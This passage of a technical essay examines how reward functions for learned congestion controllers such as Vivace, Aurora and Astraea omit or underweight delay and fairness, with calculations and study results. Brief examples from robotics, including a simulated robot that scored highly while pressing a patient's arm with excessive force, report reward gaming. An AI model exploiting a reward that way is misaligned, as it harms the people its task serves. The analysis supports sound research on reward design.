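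Dong and colleagues tested Vivace on a recorded trace of Verizon's LTE (4G) network, where buffers are deep and capacity can change drastically within milliseconds. With b = 900, Vivace had the lowest throughput of the senders they compared. I calculated the table below from percentages in their article. Its baseline is Vegas, an older algorithm that slows down as delay rises. The table also includes BBR, a Google algorithm that estimates a path's capacity and base round-trip time, and Sprout, which was designed for mobile networks.

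| Sender | Throughput (Vegas = 1) | Added delay (Vegas = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| CUBIC | 1.54 | 27 |
| Allegro, delay-sensitive | 1.42 | 24 |
| BBR | 1.41 | 2.5 |
| Vivace, b = 0 | 1.18 | 1.2 |
| Vegas | 1 | 1 |
| Sprout | 0.76 | 0.3 |
| Vivace, b = 2 | 0.74 | 0.6 |

Raising b from 0 to 2 halved the added delay but reduced throughput by 37 per cent. At 10 Mbps, b = 2 satisfies the theorem for only two senders. Dong and colleagues considered this less of a problem on LTE, where many connections are less likely to compete for the same capacity. Even with b = 2, Vivace added twice as much delay as Sprout and had slightly lower throughput.

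Allegro's delay-sensitive version added about 20 times as much delay as Vivace with no delay term. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to Allegro's aggressive behaviour on this trace. On the emulated link with changing conditions, they found that Allegro's fixed steps reduced its rate too slowly when capacity fell. A sender that scores each interval correctly can still leave a long queue if it reacts too late.

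Mazilu and colleagues also found that a delay term in the reward was not enough to keep delay low with Orca, a learned controller. When four Orca senders shared a 100 Mbps link with moderate or deep buffers, they raised delay more than either of the other two trained controllers in the study.

Tests on live mobile networks have found problems both with and without a delay term. *Statistical Learning Based Congestion Control for Real-time Video Communication* (2019), which presents a competing algorithm called Iris, compared two versions of PCC on China Mobile's LTE network. The version with a loss-based utility filled the buffer and caused extremely high delay, while the version with a delay-based utility obtained little bandwidth.

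In *Seeing Through the Fog*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) traced much of the lost bandwidth to the radio link. When a transmission error damages some data, the network sends it again and holds back the data that follows. The first recovery mechanism takes around 8 ms, but if it fails, a second one takes 60 to 120 ms. A phone must also wait for the base station's permission to upload. Together, these waits often changed the round-trip time by 40 to 50 ms on an uncongested network. In one test, Vivace's upload rate stayed below 7.5 Mbps even though capacity was available.

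Liu and colleagues then used data from the phone's modem to remove these waits from the measurements, without changing Vivace's core algorithm. On a stationary 5G phone, Vivace's throughput rose by a factor of 9.53 for downloads and 2.19 for uploads, with similar or lower round-trip times. Poor measurements of congestion therefore caused much of Vivace's throughput loss on these networks, and low delay did not require that loss.

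Because Wi-Fi is also noisy, Dong and colleagues raised the filter threshold from 0.01 to 0.05 for tests from three home Wi-Fi networks to 14 Amazon sites. Median throughput was 18.9 per cent above BBR's without the delay term (b = 0) and 11.6 per cent above it with the term (b = 900). But at the higher threshold, queueing delay could grow by almost 50 ms every second without triggering the delay term. They reported only throughput for these tests, so the results do not show how much the delay term helped people in those homes.

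### Queues that other senders keep full

The delay term can also have no effect when the measurements are accurate. Suppose several CUBIC uploads keep the 750 KB buffer full while a Vivace sender uses 10 Mbps of the 100 Mbps link. The queue cannot get any longer when Vivace tests 10.5 Mbps, and when it tests 9.5 Mbps, the CUBIC uploads can use the spare capacity and refill the queue. Even if they did not, the round-trip time would shrink by only 0.005 seconds per second, which Vivace's filter would treat as zero. The delay term is zero in both tests, so Vivace chooses its rate based on throughput and loss alone, even though everyone on the link still has a round-trip time of about 90 ms.

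Older delay-based algorithms such as FAST TCP slow down when delay rises above its minimum, so competing CUBIC traffic can take nearly all of the capacity. Dong and colleagues intended Vivace to avoid this by following the rule "care about latency when your rate selection makes a difference".

Vivace's designers tested how it shares a link with CUBIC by running one Vivace sender against a growing number of CUBIC senders. One set of tests allowed 4 Mbps of capacity and 30 KB of buffer per sender, enough to add 60 ms of delay when full. With only a few CUBIC senders, the queue was not always full, so Vivace could still shorten it by slowing down, and it got less throughput than CUBIC. As the number of CUBIC senders increased, Vivace came closer to an equal share than the other new algorithms in the comparison. The designers reported throughput but not delay for these tests.

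Mazilu and colleagues also ran Vivace against a single CUBIC sender. CUBIC took substantially more of the bandwidth whether the buffer was shallow, moderate or deep. Vivace gives up throughput to shorten the queue, but CUBIC then refills it. When Vivace competes with many CUBIC uploads, it can get a reasonable share of the link, but its delay term has little or no effect. In both cases, the full queue can degrade a video call on the same link.

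Penalising delay itself would not solve this problem. Astraea, another learned controller in the study by Mazilu and colleagues, treats any rise above its lowest measured round-trip time as a sign of congestion. When it shared a deep buffer with CUBIC, it gave up most of its bandwidth, and CUBIC filled the buffer anyway. Vivace's designers therefore had a good reason to let it compete, since a sender loses its throughput when it backs off completely, without shortening the queue.

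## How an objective drops out of a reward

PCC Allegro's designers knowingly left delay out of their default utility function, but objectives often disappear without any such decision. A formula can even contain a delay term and still give a sender almost no reason to keep delay low. An objective can drop out in at least six ways:

1. Nobody writes a term for it, because the benchmark or the customer measures something else.
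2. The formula has a term for it, but the term carries almost no weight.
3. The term uses an average, which hides the worst cases.
4. The controller cannot measure it well, or cannot tell which action caused it.
5. The training environment never produces the harm.
6. The designer leaves it out on purpose.

### The benchmark measures something else

Galliera, Morelli and colleagues (2023), in *MARLIN*, trained a congestion controller on a real network and compared it with CUBIC at sending files. Their first reward was

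r = −target ÷ (target + acknowledged)

Here "target" is the data the sender would have delivered so far if it had used the whole link, and "acknowledged" is the data the receiver has confirmed. The reward is −1 if none of the target has been confirmed and −0.5 if all of it has. This is a sensible measure for someone waiting for a file, but it omits delay. Galliera and colleagues noticed that it could favour actions that deliver more data in the short run and cause queueing delay, so they wrote a second version that gives less credit for delivered data as the round-trip time rises.

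A reward's formula can also omit a term that its description includes. *MACC* (Bai, Zhang and Xie, 2022) describes two learned controllers, one in the sender and one in the router, with a reward that penalises loss and latency. Neither of the two reward formulas has a loss term. The sender's reward, for example, is the data acknowledged minus the data in flight and the congestion window.

Driving involves many more objectives. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists eight: progress, travel time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside the car. California requires companies to report miles per disengagement, the average distance driven before the automated mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. This measure covers only distance and one type of undesirable event.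 A reward with the same gap would give the same score to a smooth trip and one full of hard acceleration. Knox and colleagues repeat an earlier warning that omitting an attribute "implicitly expresses indifference" to it.

A robotics example is more extreme. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes reward code, trains a simulated robot with it and revises the code. In one task, the robot has to scratch a patient's itch. One trained robot did well on the benchmark's main reward, although at one point it pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. It did poorly on the benchmark's separate reward for human preferences.

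### A delay term with almost no weight

Aurora is a congestion controller that uses a small neural network to choose its sending rate. Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, trained it with this reward:

reward = 10 × throughput − 1,000 × delay − 2,000 × loss

Throughput is in packets per second, delay is in seconds and loss is the fraction of packets lost. The weight of delay relative to throughput therefore depends on how fast the link is.

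With packets of 1,500 bytes, or 12,000 bits, a 6 Mbps link carries 500 packets per second. Raising throughput by 1 per cent of capacity adds 5 packets per second, which adds 50 points to the reward. Each second of delay subtracts 1,000 points, so an extra 50 ms cancels the gain. On a 100 Mbps link, 1 per cent of capacity is about 83 packets per second, or 833 points, and an extra 0.83 seconds of delay cancels the gain.

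| Link speed | Packets per second | Points for 1% of throughput | Extra delay that cancels them | Extra loss that cancels them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 Mbps | 100 | 10 | 10 ms | 0.5% |
| 6 Mbps | 500 | 50 | 50 ms | 2.5% |
| 100 Mbps | 8,333 | 833 | 833 ms | 42% |

If someone retrained Aurora on 100 Mbps links with the same formula, delay would barely affect the reward. Filling the 750 KB buffer from the earlier examples would add 60 ms of delay, which would subtract 60 points from about 83,000. On a 6 Mbps link, filling the same buffer adds one second, which subtracts 1,000 points from 5,000.

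Even a tiny weight can matter if no other term in the reward opposes it. On a constant 100 Mbps link, throughput is the same with an empty queue as with a full one, so the 60 points would favour the empty queue. But real capacity varies, and a standing queue keeps the link busy when capacity rises. If that raised throughput by 0.1 per cent, the gain of 83 points would outweigh the 60 points lost to the full buffer. Random changes in throughput during training could also hide a difference of 60 points.

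Jay and colleagues avoided this mistake by choosing weights that balanced throughput and delay on their training links, which ran at 1.2 to 6 Mbps. They tested the trained controller on emulated links of 1 to 128 Mbps and reported nearly full use of capacity, with delay far below TCP's and similar to Vivace's. This is compatible with the calculation above because the reward matters only during training. Afterwards, Aurora's neural network takes ratios and trends as input, such as current delay divided by the lowest delay so far, instead of speeds in Mbps.

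In *Towards Fair and Efficient Learning-based Congestion Control*, Liao, Tian and colleagues (2024) report a later, less favourable test of Aurora. On an emulated 100 Mbps link with a 30 ms round trip, Aurora's delay rose significantly as they enlarged the buffer, while Vivace's stayed low. Their own controller, Astraea, avoids part of the unit problem by measuring throughput as a fraction of the link's capacity, so a gain of 1 per cent has the same value at any speed. They also chose the weights so that all the terms would have similar ranges.

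Bai and colleagues used a formula for their router that mixes units even more freely:

reward = departure rate − queueing delay − queue length

The reward adds the departure rate in packets per second and subtracts the delay in seconds, with no weights to put them on a common scale. The simulated link ran at 20 Mbps with a queue of up to 385 packets. If the packets are 1,500 bytes, the departure rate can add 1,667 points, while the delay term subtracts only 0.23 points for a full queue. The reward still penalises a long queue because the queue-length term subtracts another 385 points.

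Queue length and queueing delay measure nearly the same thing here, and Knox and colleagues advise designers to remove such redundancy. If a designer removed queue length and kept delay, the formula would be simpler but would barely penalize a full queue.

### Averages that hide the slowest requests

Suppose a server answers 99 requests in 20 ms each and one request in 2 seconds. The average is

(99 × 20 + 2,000) ÷ 100 = 39.8 ms

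A second server answers every request in 40 ms. A reward based on average delay would slightly favour the first server, although one in a hundred of its users waits 2 seconds. The problem gets worse when a task needs many requests. If a web page makes 50 requests and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of taking 2 seconds, about 39 per cent of page loads include at least one slow request.

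Percentiles help only if they are high enough to capture the slowest requests. In this example, the median and the 99th percentile are both 20 ms, under the common definition that 99 per cent of values are at or below the 99th percentile. Only the maximum or a higher percentile would show the slow request.

Adding up penalties over time can hide a short spike in the same way. If the penalty is proportional to delay, the sender receives the same total penalty whether a queue adds 600 ms of delay for ten seconds of a ten-minute call or 10 ms throughout. People would hardly notice the constant 10 ms, but the spike would interrupt their conversation.

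### Delay that is hard to measure or trace to an action

Noisy readings reduced Vivace's throughput on mobile networks, but a steady reading can also be wrong. A sender usually estimates queueing delay by comparing the current round-trip time with the lowest it has measured, as Galliera and colleagues do in MARLIN's delay penalty. Suppose other senders are already keeping a 60 ms queue on a path with a base round-trip time of 30 ms. A new sender's lowest reading will be 90 ms, so it will treat the existing queue as part of the path's normal delay until the queue drains.

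Even with perfect measurements, a sender learns the effect of an action at least one round trip later. MARLIN therefore waits at least that long between actions. Otherwise, it might attribute the effects of one action to a later one.

A full queue may take much longer to develop. The discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less, determines how much that future harm affects training. Jay and colleagues trained Aurora with three values of γ. With γ = 0, where only the immediate reward counts, training failed to produce a useful controller. With γ = 0.5, it eventually produced a reasonable one, and with γ = 0.99 it did so much faster.

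Astraea uses a discount factor of γ = 0.98 and chooses an action every 30 ms, so a penalty one second in the future counts for about half as much as an immediate one, and a penalty 5.5 seconds away counts for about 2.5 per cent as much. In the earlier example, four Allegro senders took 5.5 seconds to fill a 750 KB buffer. With discounting like Astraea's, a penalty for the eventual packet loss would have little influence on the actions that started to fill the buffer. A delay penalty would start sooner, because delay rises as the queue grows.

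Human judges can miss an objective too. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched videos of simulated robots and rated how well they had completed their tasks. Their ratings agreed fairly well with the benchmark on simple object-handling tasks (a correlation of 0.78), but less well on tasks that involved assisting a patient (0.36). The researchers suggest the agreement was lower because success on the patient tasks depended on things that are hard to see, such as the force of a robot's arm. They expect the same problem when a vision-language model judges the videos.

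### Training that never produces the harm

A well-weighted delay term has little effect on training if delay never becomes large. Suppose a designer trains a controller only on the 100 Mbps link with the 37.5 KB buffer described earlier. With a penalty of 1,000 points per second of delay, a full queue there lowers the reward by only 3 points. The designer then installs the controller on the 10 Mbps uplink, where a full buffer adds 600 ms. The controller was penalised very little for full queues in training, so its behaviour on the uplink depends on how the neural network generalises.

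Aurora's simulator avoided this problem. Jay and colleagues drew buffer sizes from 2 to 2,981 packets on a logarithmic scale, so about half the links had room for fewer than 77 packets. But the links were slow enough that even a 77-packet queue added between 0.15 and 0.77 seconds of delay. Liao and colleagues trained Astraea at 40 to 160 Mbps with buffers of up to 16 times the bandwidth-delay product, which can multiply the round-trip time by 17 when full.

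MARLIN's training covered a narrower range. Galliera and colleagues limited the congestion window to 50 KB on a link of about 250 KB per second with 100 ms of added delay. The path could hold about 25 KB, so MARLIN's packets could add only about 100 ms of queueing delay. The limit was reasonable for that network, and the controller never reached it after an initial phase of random actions. But MARLIN never filled a much larger buffer during this training.

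Designers can also look for environments where a reward is likely to fail. According to *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), the method in *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) shows experts environments in which the current reward encourages the wrong behaviour, so that they can revise it. Fourteen robotics experts tried this and other methods on simplified driving tasks, with four rounds of revision. The researchers counted violations such as collisions, leaving the track and stopping, using seven criteria that they deliberately kept out of the reward, so a policy could earn a high reward and still fail the tests.

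### Leaving delay out on purpose

Jay and colleagues contrast online games, which may need very low delay, with large file transfers, for which bandwidth matters much more. On a link that nobody else is using, a delay penalty could slow such a transfer without any benefit.

There is also a good reason to allow a small queue. Suppose the capacity of a 100 Mbps link suddenly rises to 150 Mbps, but the sender needs 30 ms to react. To use all the new capacity in the meantime, the link needs an extra

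50,000,000 bits per second × 0.030 seconds = 1,500,000 bits = 187.5 KB

A queue of that size adds 15 ms of delay at 100 Mbps. If the queue is empty, a third of the link's new capacity goes unused until the sender speeds up.

Astraea's reward therefore has a tolerance band. Its delay penalty is zero as long as the average delay is at most (1 + β) times the base delay, where β sets the width of the band. Above that, the penalty is

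(average delay − (1 + β) × base delay) × sending rate

Liao and colleagues credit Orca's designers with the idea of ignoring small queueing delays so that senders can reach full throughput on links with changing capacity. On the 100 Mbps test link, Astraea used almost all the capacity once the buffer exceeded a tenth of the bandwidth-delay product. Its delay was slightly higher than Vivace's, a tradeoff Liao and colleagues accept for high throughput.

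This band widens with the path's base delay. If β were 0.5, a sender could add 10 ms without penalty on a path with a base delay of 20 ms, but 70 ms on one with a base delay of 140 ms. Someone making a call over the longer path already has less room for extra delay, yet the reward allows a longer queue there. A fixed limit in milliseconds would match people's needs better, though it might reduce throughput on long paths.

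MARLIN's second reward penalises small delays lightly instead of ignoring them. It multiplies the acknowledged data by (1 − penalty), and the penalty grows in stages as the round-trip time rises above its lowest value. For a lowest value of 100 ms, and a sender that has delivered all the data it should have, the formula gives these results:

| Round-trip time | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 0 | −0.50 |
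| 104 ms | 0.004 | −0.50 |
| 150 ms | 0.25 | −0.57 |
| 170 ms | 0.70 | −0.77 |
| 200 ms or more | 0.99 | −0.99 |

The light penalty for the first few milliseconds is unlikely to hurt anyone. The cap on the penalty at high latency is riskier, because a round trip of 2 seconds is penalized no more than one of 200 ms. If a sender cannot get below 200 ms, perhaps because of other traffic, this reward provides no incentive to stop the queue from growing further.

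Leaving delay out of the reward is reasonable when the delay bothers no one. This is the case if the transfer is alone on the link, if the router gives it a separate queue, or if the buffer is so small that even a full queue adds only a few milliseconds. A tolerance band is reasonable if the extra delay is small for the most sensitive user of the queue. Fifteen milliseconds would usually be fine for a call, but not for a competitive game.

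The sender's designer usually cannot check these conditions, because they depend on the router and on what other people are doing. A household's overnight backup may be harmless until it runs late and overlaps with a morning video call. Galliera and colleagues also deliberately left fairness to other traffic out of MARLIN and said they would study it later. Stating the omission at least lets prospective users of the controller know what they still need to test.

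### How people write rewards in practice

Several of these mistakes are common even among experts. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied ten of them closely, mostly by corresponding with the researchers. For nine of the ten, they could calculate the reward for a car that stays parked and for one that drives halfway to its destination and then crashes. Seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher than staying parked.

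A reward can rank these outcomes correctly and still give collisions too little weight. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, illustrate preferences with a reward of 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. If the car crashes on one trip in ten, its average reward is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4

This is better than the 0 it would get for staying parked. Driving earns more reward on average as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six.

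Knox and colleagues made the same kind of calculation for the nine published rewards and compared the results with estimates of human crash rates. Even under the strictest reward, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States and still be acceptable. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real safety standards do not apply, but the others were supposed to represent driving.

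Eight teams told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards. All eight started with a weighted sum, then adjusted the weights or terms by trial and error until the car behaved satisfactorily. Knox and colleagues suspect that this is why they found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes. Trial and error can catch obvious failures, but only in the behavior that designers look at. A network designer who adjusts a reward while watching throughput and loss may never notice that it omits delay.

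Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts, and 92 per cent said they had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. They then asked 30 experts to train a character in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The character's goal was to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without hunger, but it could eat only when it was not thirsty. The experts chose the learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

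Even in this simple game, 53 per cent of the experts wrote a reward whose best strategy differed significantly from what they wanted. 68 per cent overfitted the reward, so that it suited their chosen algorithm or settings but did worse with others. Booth and colleagues traced some of the errors to the experts' tendency to grade each situation on its own, whereas the algorithm adds up the rewards over time. For example, if being hungry but not thirsty earns as much as having eaten, the best strategy is to stay by the water and keep drinking.

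Better feedback seems to help people choose and adjust rewards. Muslimani and colleagues developed a score that measures how often a reward ranks two behaviours in the same order as a person does. It runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Eleven practitioners used it to choose between rewards for the same hunger-and-thirst game, and it increased their rate of successful choices by 41 per cent.

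In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights in the reward for a simulated lunar lander. All of them saw 15 pairs of video clips, an expert's preferences between the clips, and the total reward that their current weights gave each clip. Six also saw the agreement score. Landers trained with these six participants' rewards touched down on the target in an average of 63 per cent of test runs, compared with 20 per cent for the other five. The groups were very small and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Setting the weights also remained laborious, as participants changed weights an average of 44 times with the score and 50 times without it.

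This experiment tested how well people set weights, not whether they notice a missing term. Muslimani and colleagues assumed that the eight available features were sufficient to describe the task. If a congestion controller's reward had eight features and none measured delay, no choice of weights would make the reward account for it. The score could still reveal the gap if the expert compared examples that differed only in delay. Suppose the reward ranks ten pairs as the expert does but rates the examples in five other pairs as equal because it does not measure delay. The score would then be at most 10 ÷ √(15 × 10), or about 0.82, whatever the weights.

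Automating reward design does not necessarily add missing terms either. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, further rounds of revision by language models brought diminishing returns. The researchers think this is probably because most of the rewards were weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjusted the weights instead of changing the structure. On simulated walking and crawling tasks, 9 of the 67 trained robots earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged the movement of all nine unnatural. The only raters were two of the researchers, but the team also wrote two simple control programs by hand, one that hopped backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned similar rewards. The benchmark's own reward therefore allowed a high score without normal walking or crawling, no matter how the training reward was produced.

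## Costs to other users of the same link

Even a reward that includes accurately measured and sensibly weighted delay can miss most of the harm that a sender causes. Learned controllers usually compute their reward from one sender's own packets. Other users of the link wait in the same queue and compete for the same capacity, but what happens to them doesn't affect the reward.

### What a sender's own measurements leave out

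Suppose four senders share a 6 Mbps link, which carries 500 packets per second. One of them uses Aurora's reward, which adds 10 points for each packet delivered per second and subtracts 1,000 points per second of delay. By keeping a 60 ms queue, this sender can use capacity that would otherwise go idle and deliver 10 more packets per second. That adds 100 points for throughput and subtracts 60 for delay, for a net gain of 40. The queue also delays the other three senders' packets by 60 ms. By the same formula, those senders lose 180 points in total, but the first sender's reward includes none of this loss.

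On a full link, one sender can gain bandwidth only if others lose it. If a sender goes from 125 to 225 packets per second, its reward rises by 1,000 points and the others' rewards fall by a total of 1,000 points.

Training on the sum of everyone's rewards would teach the senders to avoid the 60 ms queue, which would subtract 240 points from the sum and add only 100. But moving bandwidth from one sender to another would leave the sum unchanged, even if one sender took the whole link. Fairness, meaning how evenly the senders divide the link, would therefore need its own reward term or some other mechanism.

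A fairness term cannot replace a delay term. If a backup and a video call each have a fair share of 50 Mbps on a 100 Mbps link, and the call needs only 3 Mbps, the call gets all the throughput it needs. But its packets are still delayed if the backup keeps a long queue.

### Rewards without a fairness term

In *Reinforcement Learning-based Congestion Control*, Giacomoni and Parisis (2024) tested how learned controllers share a link. They found unfairness in almost all the network setups they tried and attributed it to rewards that did not include fairness. The controllers quickly took all the available bandwidth and performed well under random packet loss, but they lost too many packets in normal operation.

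Aurora is an extreme example. Liao and colleagues ran several Aurora senders on an 80 Mbps link with a base round-trip time of 60 ms and a 4.8 MB buffer. One sender sent data so aggressively that the others got no bandwidth. In another test, on a 100 Mbps link, Aurora was among the algorithms that took 10 to 60 times as much throughput as the average competing CUBIC sender.

A congestion controller can share a link fairly even if its objective has no fairness term. Allegro's utility function has none, yet its only equilibrium gives every sender the same rate. Aurora had no mechanism that led to equal rates. Its designers trained it with one sender at a time, so training never included a case where it could take bandwidth from another sender.

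### Astraea's fairness term

Liao and colleagues designed Astraea to fix this. Its reward is

R = c₀ × throughput − c₁ × delay − c₂ × loss − c₃ × unfairness − c₄ × instability

with weights of 0.1, 0.02, 1, 0.02 and 0.01. The terms cover all the senders on the link:

- Throughput is their combined throughput divided by the link's capacity.
- Delay is the penalty with a tolerance band described earlier, based on the senders' average delay.
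- Loss is the average across senders of lost data relative to throughput.
- Unfairness is the standard deviation of the senders' throughputs, averaged over the last five 30 ms intervals, divided by their combined throughput.
- Instability is how much each sender's throughput varies over those five intervals, relative to its own average.

Researchers often measure fairness with Jain's index, which equals (Σxᵢ)² ÷ (n × Σxᵢ²) for n senders with throughputs xᵢ. It is 1 when all shares are equal and 1/n when one sender has everything. For two senders that fill a 100 Mbps link, Astraea's formula gives these values:

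| Shares (Mbps) | Jain's index | Throughput reward | Unfairness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 1.00 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 60 and 40 | 0.96 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| 80 and 20 | 0.74 | 0.1 | 0.006 |
| 100 and 0 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.010 |

Liao and colleagues used the standard deviation for training because Jain's index barely changes when shares are nearly equal. One sender taking the whole link lowers the reward only as much as leaving 10 per cent of the link idle. But the throughput term is the same for every split, so an unequal split earns nothing there to offset the penalty.

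A sender cannot compute this reward alone because it cannot measure the others' throughput. Liao and colleagues therefore trained two to five senders together on an emulated link, with random starting times and different round-trip times. The senders all used the same neural network, which chose each sender's rate using only that sender's measurements. A central program collected all the measurements and gave the senders a shared reward. A second neural network, the critic, learned to predict future reward from this global information, including the link's capacity and the number of senders, and its predictions guided the first network's training.

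After training, an Astraea sender needs only its policy network, which runs without information about other senders. The sender has learned to tolerate more delay when its own throughput is low, so when several Astraea senders share a queue, the faster ones slow down first and leave capacity for the slower ones.

In Liao and colleagues' tests with several senders, Astraea averaged 0.991 on Jain's fairness index. After a sender joined or left, the senders took an average of 0.4 seconds to settle at their new shares, compared with 3.4 seconds for Vivace. However, in the Sussex group's follow-up, Mazilu and colleagues found that the published test configuration used fair queueing, so the router may have been responsible for the equal shares. They could not be certain of this, but when they tested Astraea with an ordinary shared queue, its fairness was very good rather than exceptional.

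### A penalty based on a sender's own estimate

A simpler approach is to keep Aurora's reward and subtract a penalty whenever a sender exceeds its estimated fair share. Mbrice and Liu (2026) tried this in a student course report, *Fair-Aurora*, with penalty weights from 0.5 to 5. In each test, a modified sender competed with an unmodified Aurora sender.

Jain's index rose from 0.81 at a penalty weight of 0.5 to 0.88 at a weight of 2, then fell to 0.64 at a weight of 5. Mbrice and Liu suggest that the sender with the heaviest penalty learned to take bandwidth before its competitor arrived and then keep it. Two unmodified Aurora senders scored 0.90, so none of the penalties improved fairness over the original. Even 0.90 is not especially fair, since two senders score that when one has twice the other's throughput.

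The unmodified senders also shared the link much better than they did in Liao and colleagues' test. Mbrice and Liu used a simplified simulator and trained each version only once, so chance may explain some of the differences between versions.

Harm is the fraction of its throughput that a CUBIC sender loses when another sender joins the link. Unmodified Aurora got 9.5 times CUBIC's throughput, but the average harm was only 24 per cent. These figures imply that CUBIC would have got roughly 0.4 Mbps by itself, so Aurora caused only a small part of the gap. The fairness penalty, which was based on sharing with another Aurora sender, increased the harm to 33 per cent at a weight of 2. Raising the weight on packet loss from 2,000 to 8,000 instead of adding this penalty reduced the harm to 12 per cent.

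### Tests with more than one sender

Mazilu and colleagues criticise earlier evaluations, including those of Aurora and Orca, for sending a single stream of data over a single path. Such a test can show whether a controller fills a link, but not whether it harms other users, because no one else is using the link. The sender soon settles on a rate that produces a high reward, and little in the test then causes it to change that rate. In some of Orca's tests on the public Internet, it was unclear whether the sender encountered any congestion.

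In their own study, Mazilu and colleagues analysed 6,270 flows, or individual transfers, over 404 hours. They compared four learning-based controllers with CUBIC and BBRv3, the third version of Google's BBR. The four were Orca, which combines a trained neural network with CUBIC; Sage, which learned from recordings of existing algorithms; and Astraea and Vivace, both described above. In the main fairness tests, one sender started on a 100 Mbps link and a second joined it later. The base round-trip time ranged from 20 to 200 ms, and the buffers were 0.2, 1 and 4 bandwidth-delay products (BDPs). They ran each test five times and compared the two senders' throughputs near the end.

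| | Two identical senders, same base round-trip time | Two identical senders, different base round-trip times | Against one CUBIC sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | Often less fair than CUBIC | Very unfair with buffers of 1 and 4 BDPs | Takes nearly everything with the smallest buffer |
| Sage | Mostly fair | Fairer than CUBIC up to about 100 ms | Gives up most of its bandwidth with larger buffers |
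| Astraea | Fair up to 140 ms, less fair at 160 to 200 ms | Fairest of the six | Gives up more bandwidth as the buffer grows |
| Vivace | Fair, but no fairer than CUBIC | Unfair in favour of the shorter round trip | Gets much less than CUBIC |
| CUBIC | Fair, but slow to even out with the largest buffer | Unfair, especially with the smallest buffer | (not applicable) |
| BBRv3 | Fair except with the largest buffer | Depends on the buffer | Takes more than CUBIC with smaller buffers |

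With a buffer of 1 BDP, one of two identical Orca senders consistently got more than twice the other's throughput, although Orca's designers expected CUBIC's rules and the use of power in the reward to produce fairness. Power measures one sender's throughput and delay, so it does not directly penalise a sender for taking a larger share of the link.

Astraea's fairness term worked well under its training conditions, which included base round-trip times of 10 to 140 ms, and on a path with three bottlenecks, which had not been part of its training. But fairness fell when both senders had round-trip times of 160 to 200 ms, or when the link was slower than the 40 Mbps minimum used in training. Even at 20 ms, some senders did not get a fair share in a test with four Astraea senders.

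With four senders at 200 ms, the first Astraea sender kept much more bandwidth than those that joined later, though delay stayed low. Measuring only total throughput and delay would not have revealed this imbalance.

Astraea's treatment of CUBIC also depended on buffer size. On a 100 Mbps link with a base round-trip time of 30 ms, a full buffer of 0.2 BDP adds only 6 ms of delay. The resulting delay penalty was too small to make Astraea slow down, and when it competed with several CUBIC senders, it got at least ten times their average throughput. With larger buffers, CUBIC caused more delay and Astraea gave up bandwidth. Astraea had learned from its fairness term to share with other Astraea senders, so its behaviour towards CUBIC depended largely on the delay term.

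Most of the learned controllers kept delay low when four senders shared a link, but Orca, as described earlier, did not. Sage added the least delay and Astraea also added little, while CUBIC and BBRv3 added much more.

The trained controllers did worse when the network itself changed. In the test described earlier, where the capacity and base round-trip time changed every ten seconds, Astraea achieved less than half the best possible throughput and Sage did worst, while CUBIC did best. In a second test, Mazilu and colleagues kept the base round-trip time at 100 ms and introduced random packet loss of up to 5 per cent. The trained controllers then did slightly better and CUBIC did very poorly. Mazilu and colleagues blame the first result partly on rewards that rely on the lowest round-trip time or highest throughput seen so far, which can become outdated when the path changes. Astraea's training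 had not included such changes.

The study used emulated links and large transfers, so it shows how backups or downloads might share a link. It did not measure the effect on a call or web page in the same queue.

Some of Astraea's designers have since tried to make fairness less dependent on the training conditions. In *Achieving Fairness Generalizability for Learning-based Congestion Control with Jury* (2025), Tian, Liao and colleagues proposed a controller whose neural network receives only changes in relative delay and loss, not throughput. According to Mazilu and colleagues, the network outputs a range of possible rate changes, and a separate rule chooses one based on how much of the bottleneck the sender seems to occupy. Tian, Liao and colleagues report good fairness far outside the training range, but Mazilu and colleagues could not include the controller in their comparison because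 neither the code nor a clear procedure for reproducing the results was available.

### One fair equilibrium in a datacentre

Datacentres give designers more control because one operator can choose the algorithm for every sender. Tessler, Shpigelman and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Datacenter Congestion Control*, used a reward that encourages equal shares without measuring fairness:

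reward = −(target − (RTT ÷ base RTT) × √rate)²

All senders have the same target. The reward reaches its maximum of zero when the second part equals the target. Senders that share a congested switch see nearly the same relative increase in round-trip time, so they can all reach the target only if they send at the same rate.

Suppose two senders use 64 and 36 per cent of a link, the round-trip time is twice its base value, and each sender has a target of 1.41 for the round-trip time ratio multiplied by the square root of its share of the link. The faster sender is at 2 × √0.64 = 1.6, so it should slow down. The slower sender is at 2 × √0.36 = 1.2, so it should speed up. At 50 per cent each, both meet the target, since 2 × √0.5 ≈ 1.41.

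This reward allows delay to grow with the number of senders. When N senders share a full link equally, the round-trip time divided by its base value is target × √N. Going from 128 to 8,192 senders would make the round-trip time eight times as long. A lower target would shorten the queue but could leave more capacity unused.

Tessler and colleagues trained the controller with two, four and eight senders, then tested it with many more in a simulator. The table compares it with DCQCN, a hand-written algorithm that responds when switches mark packets to signal congestion.

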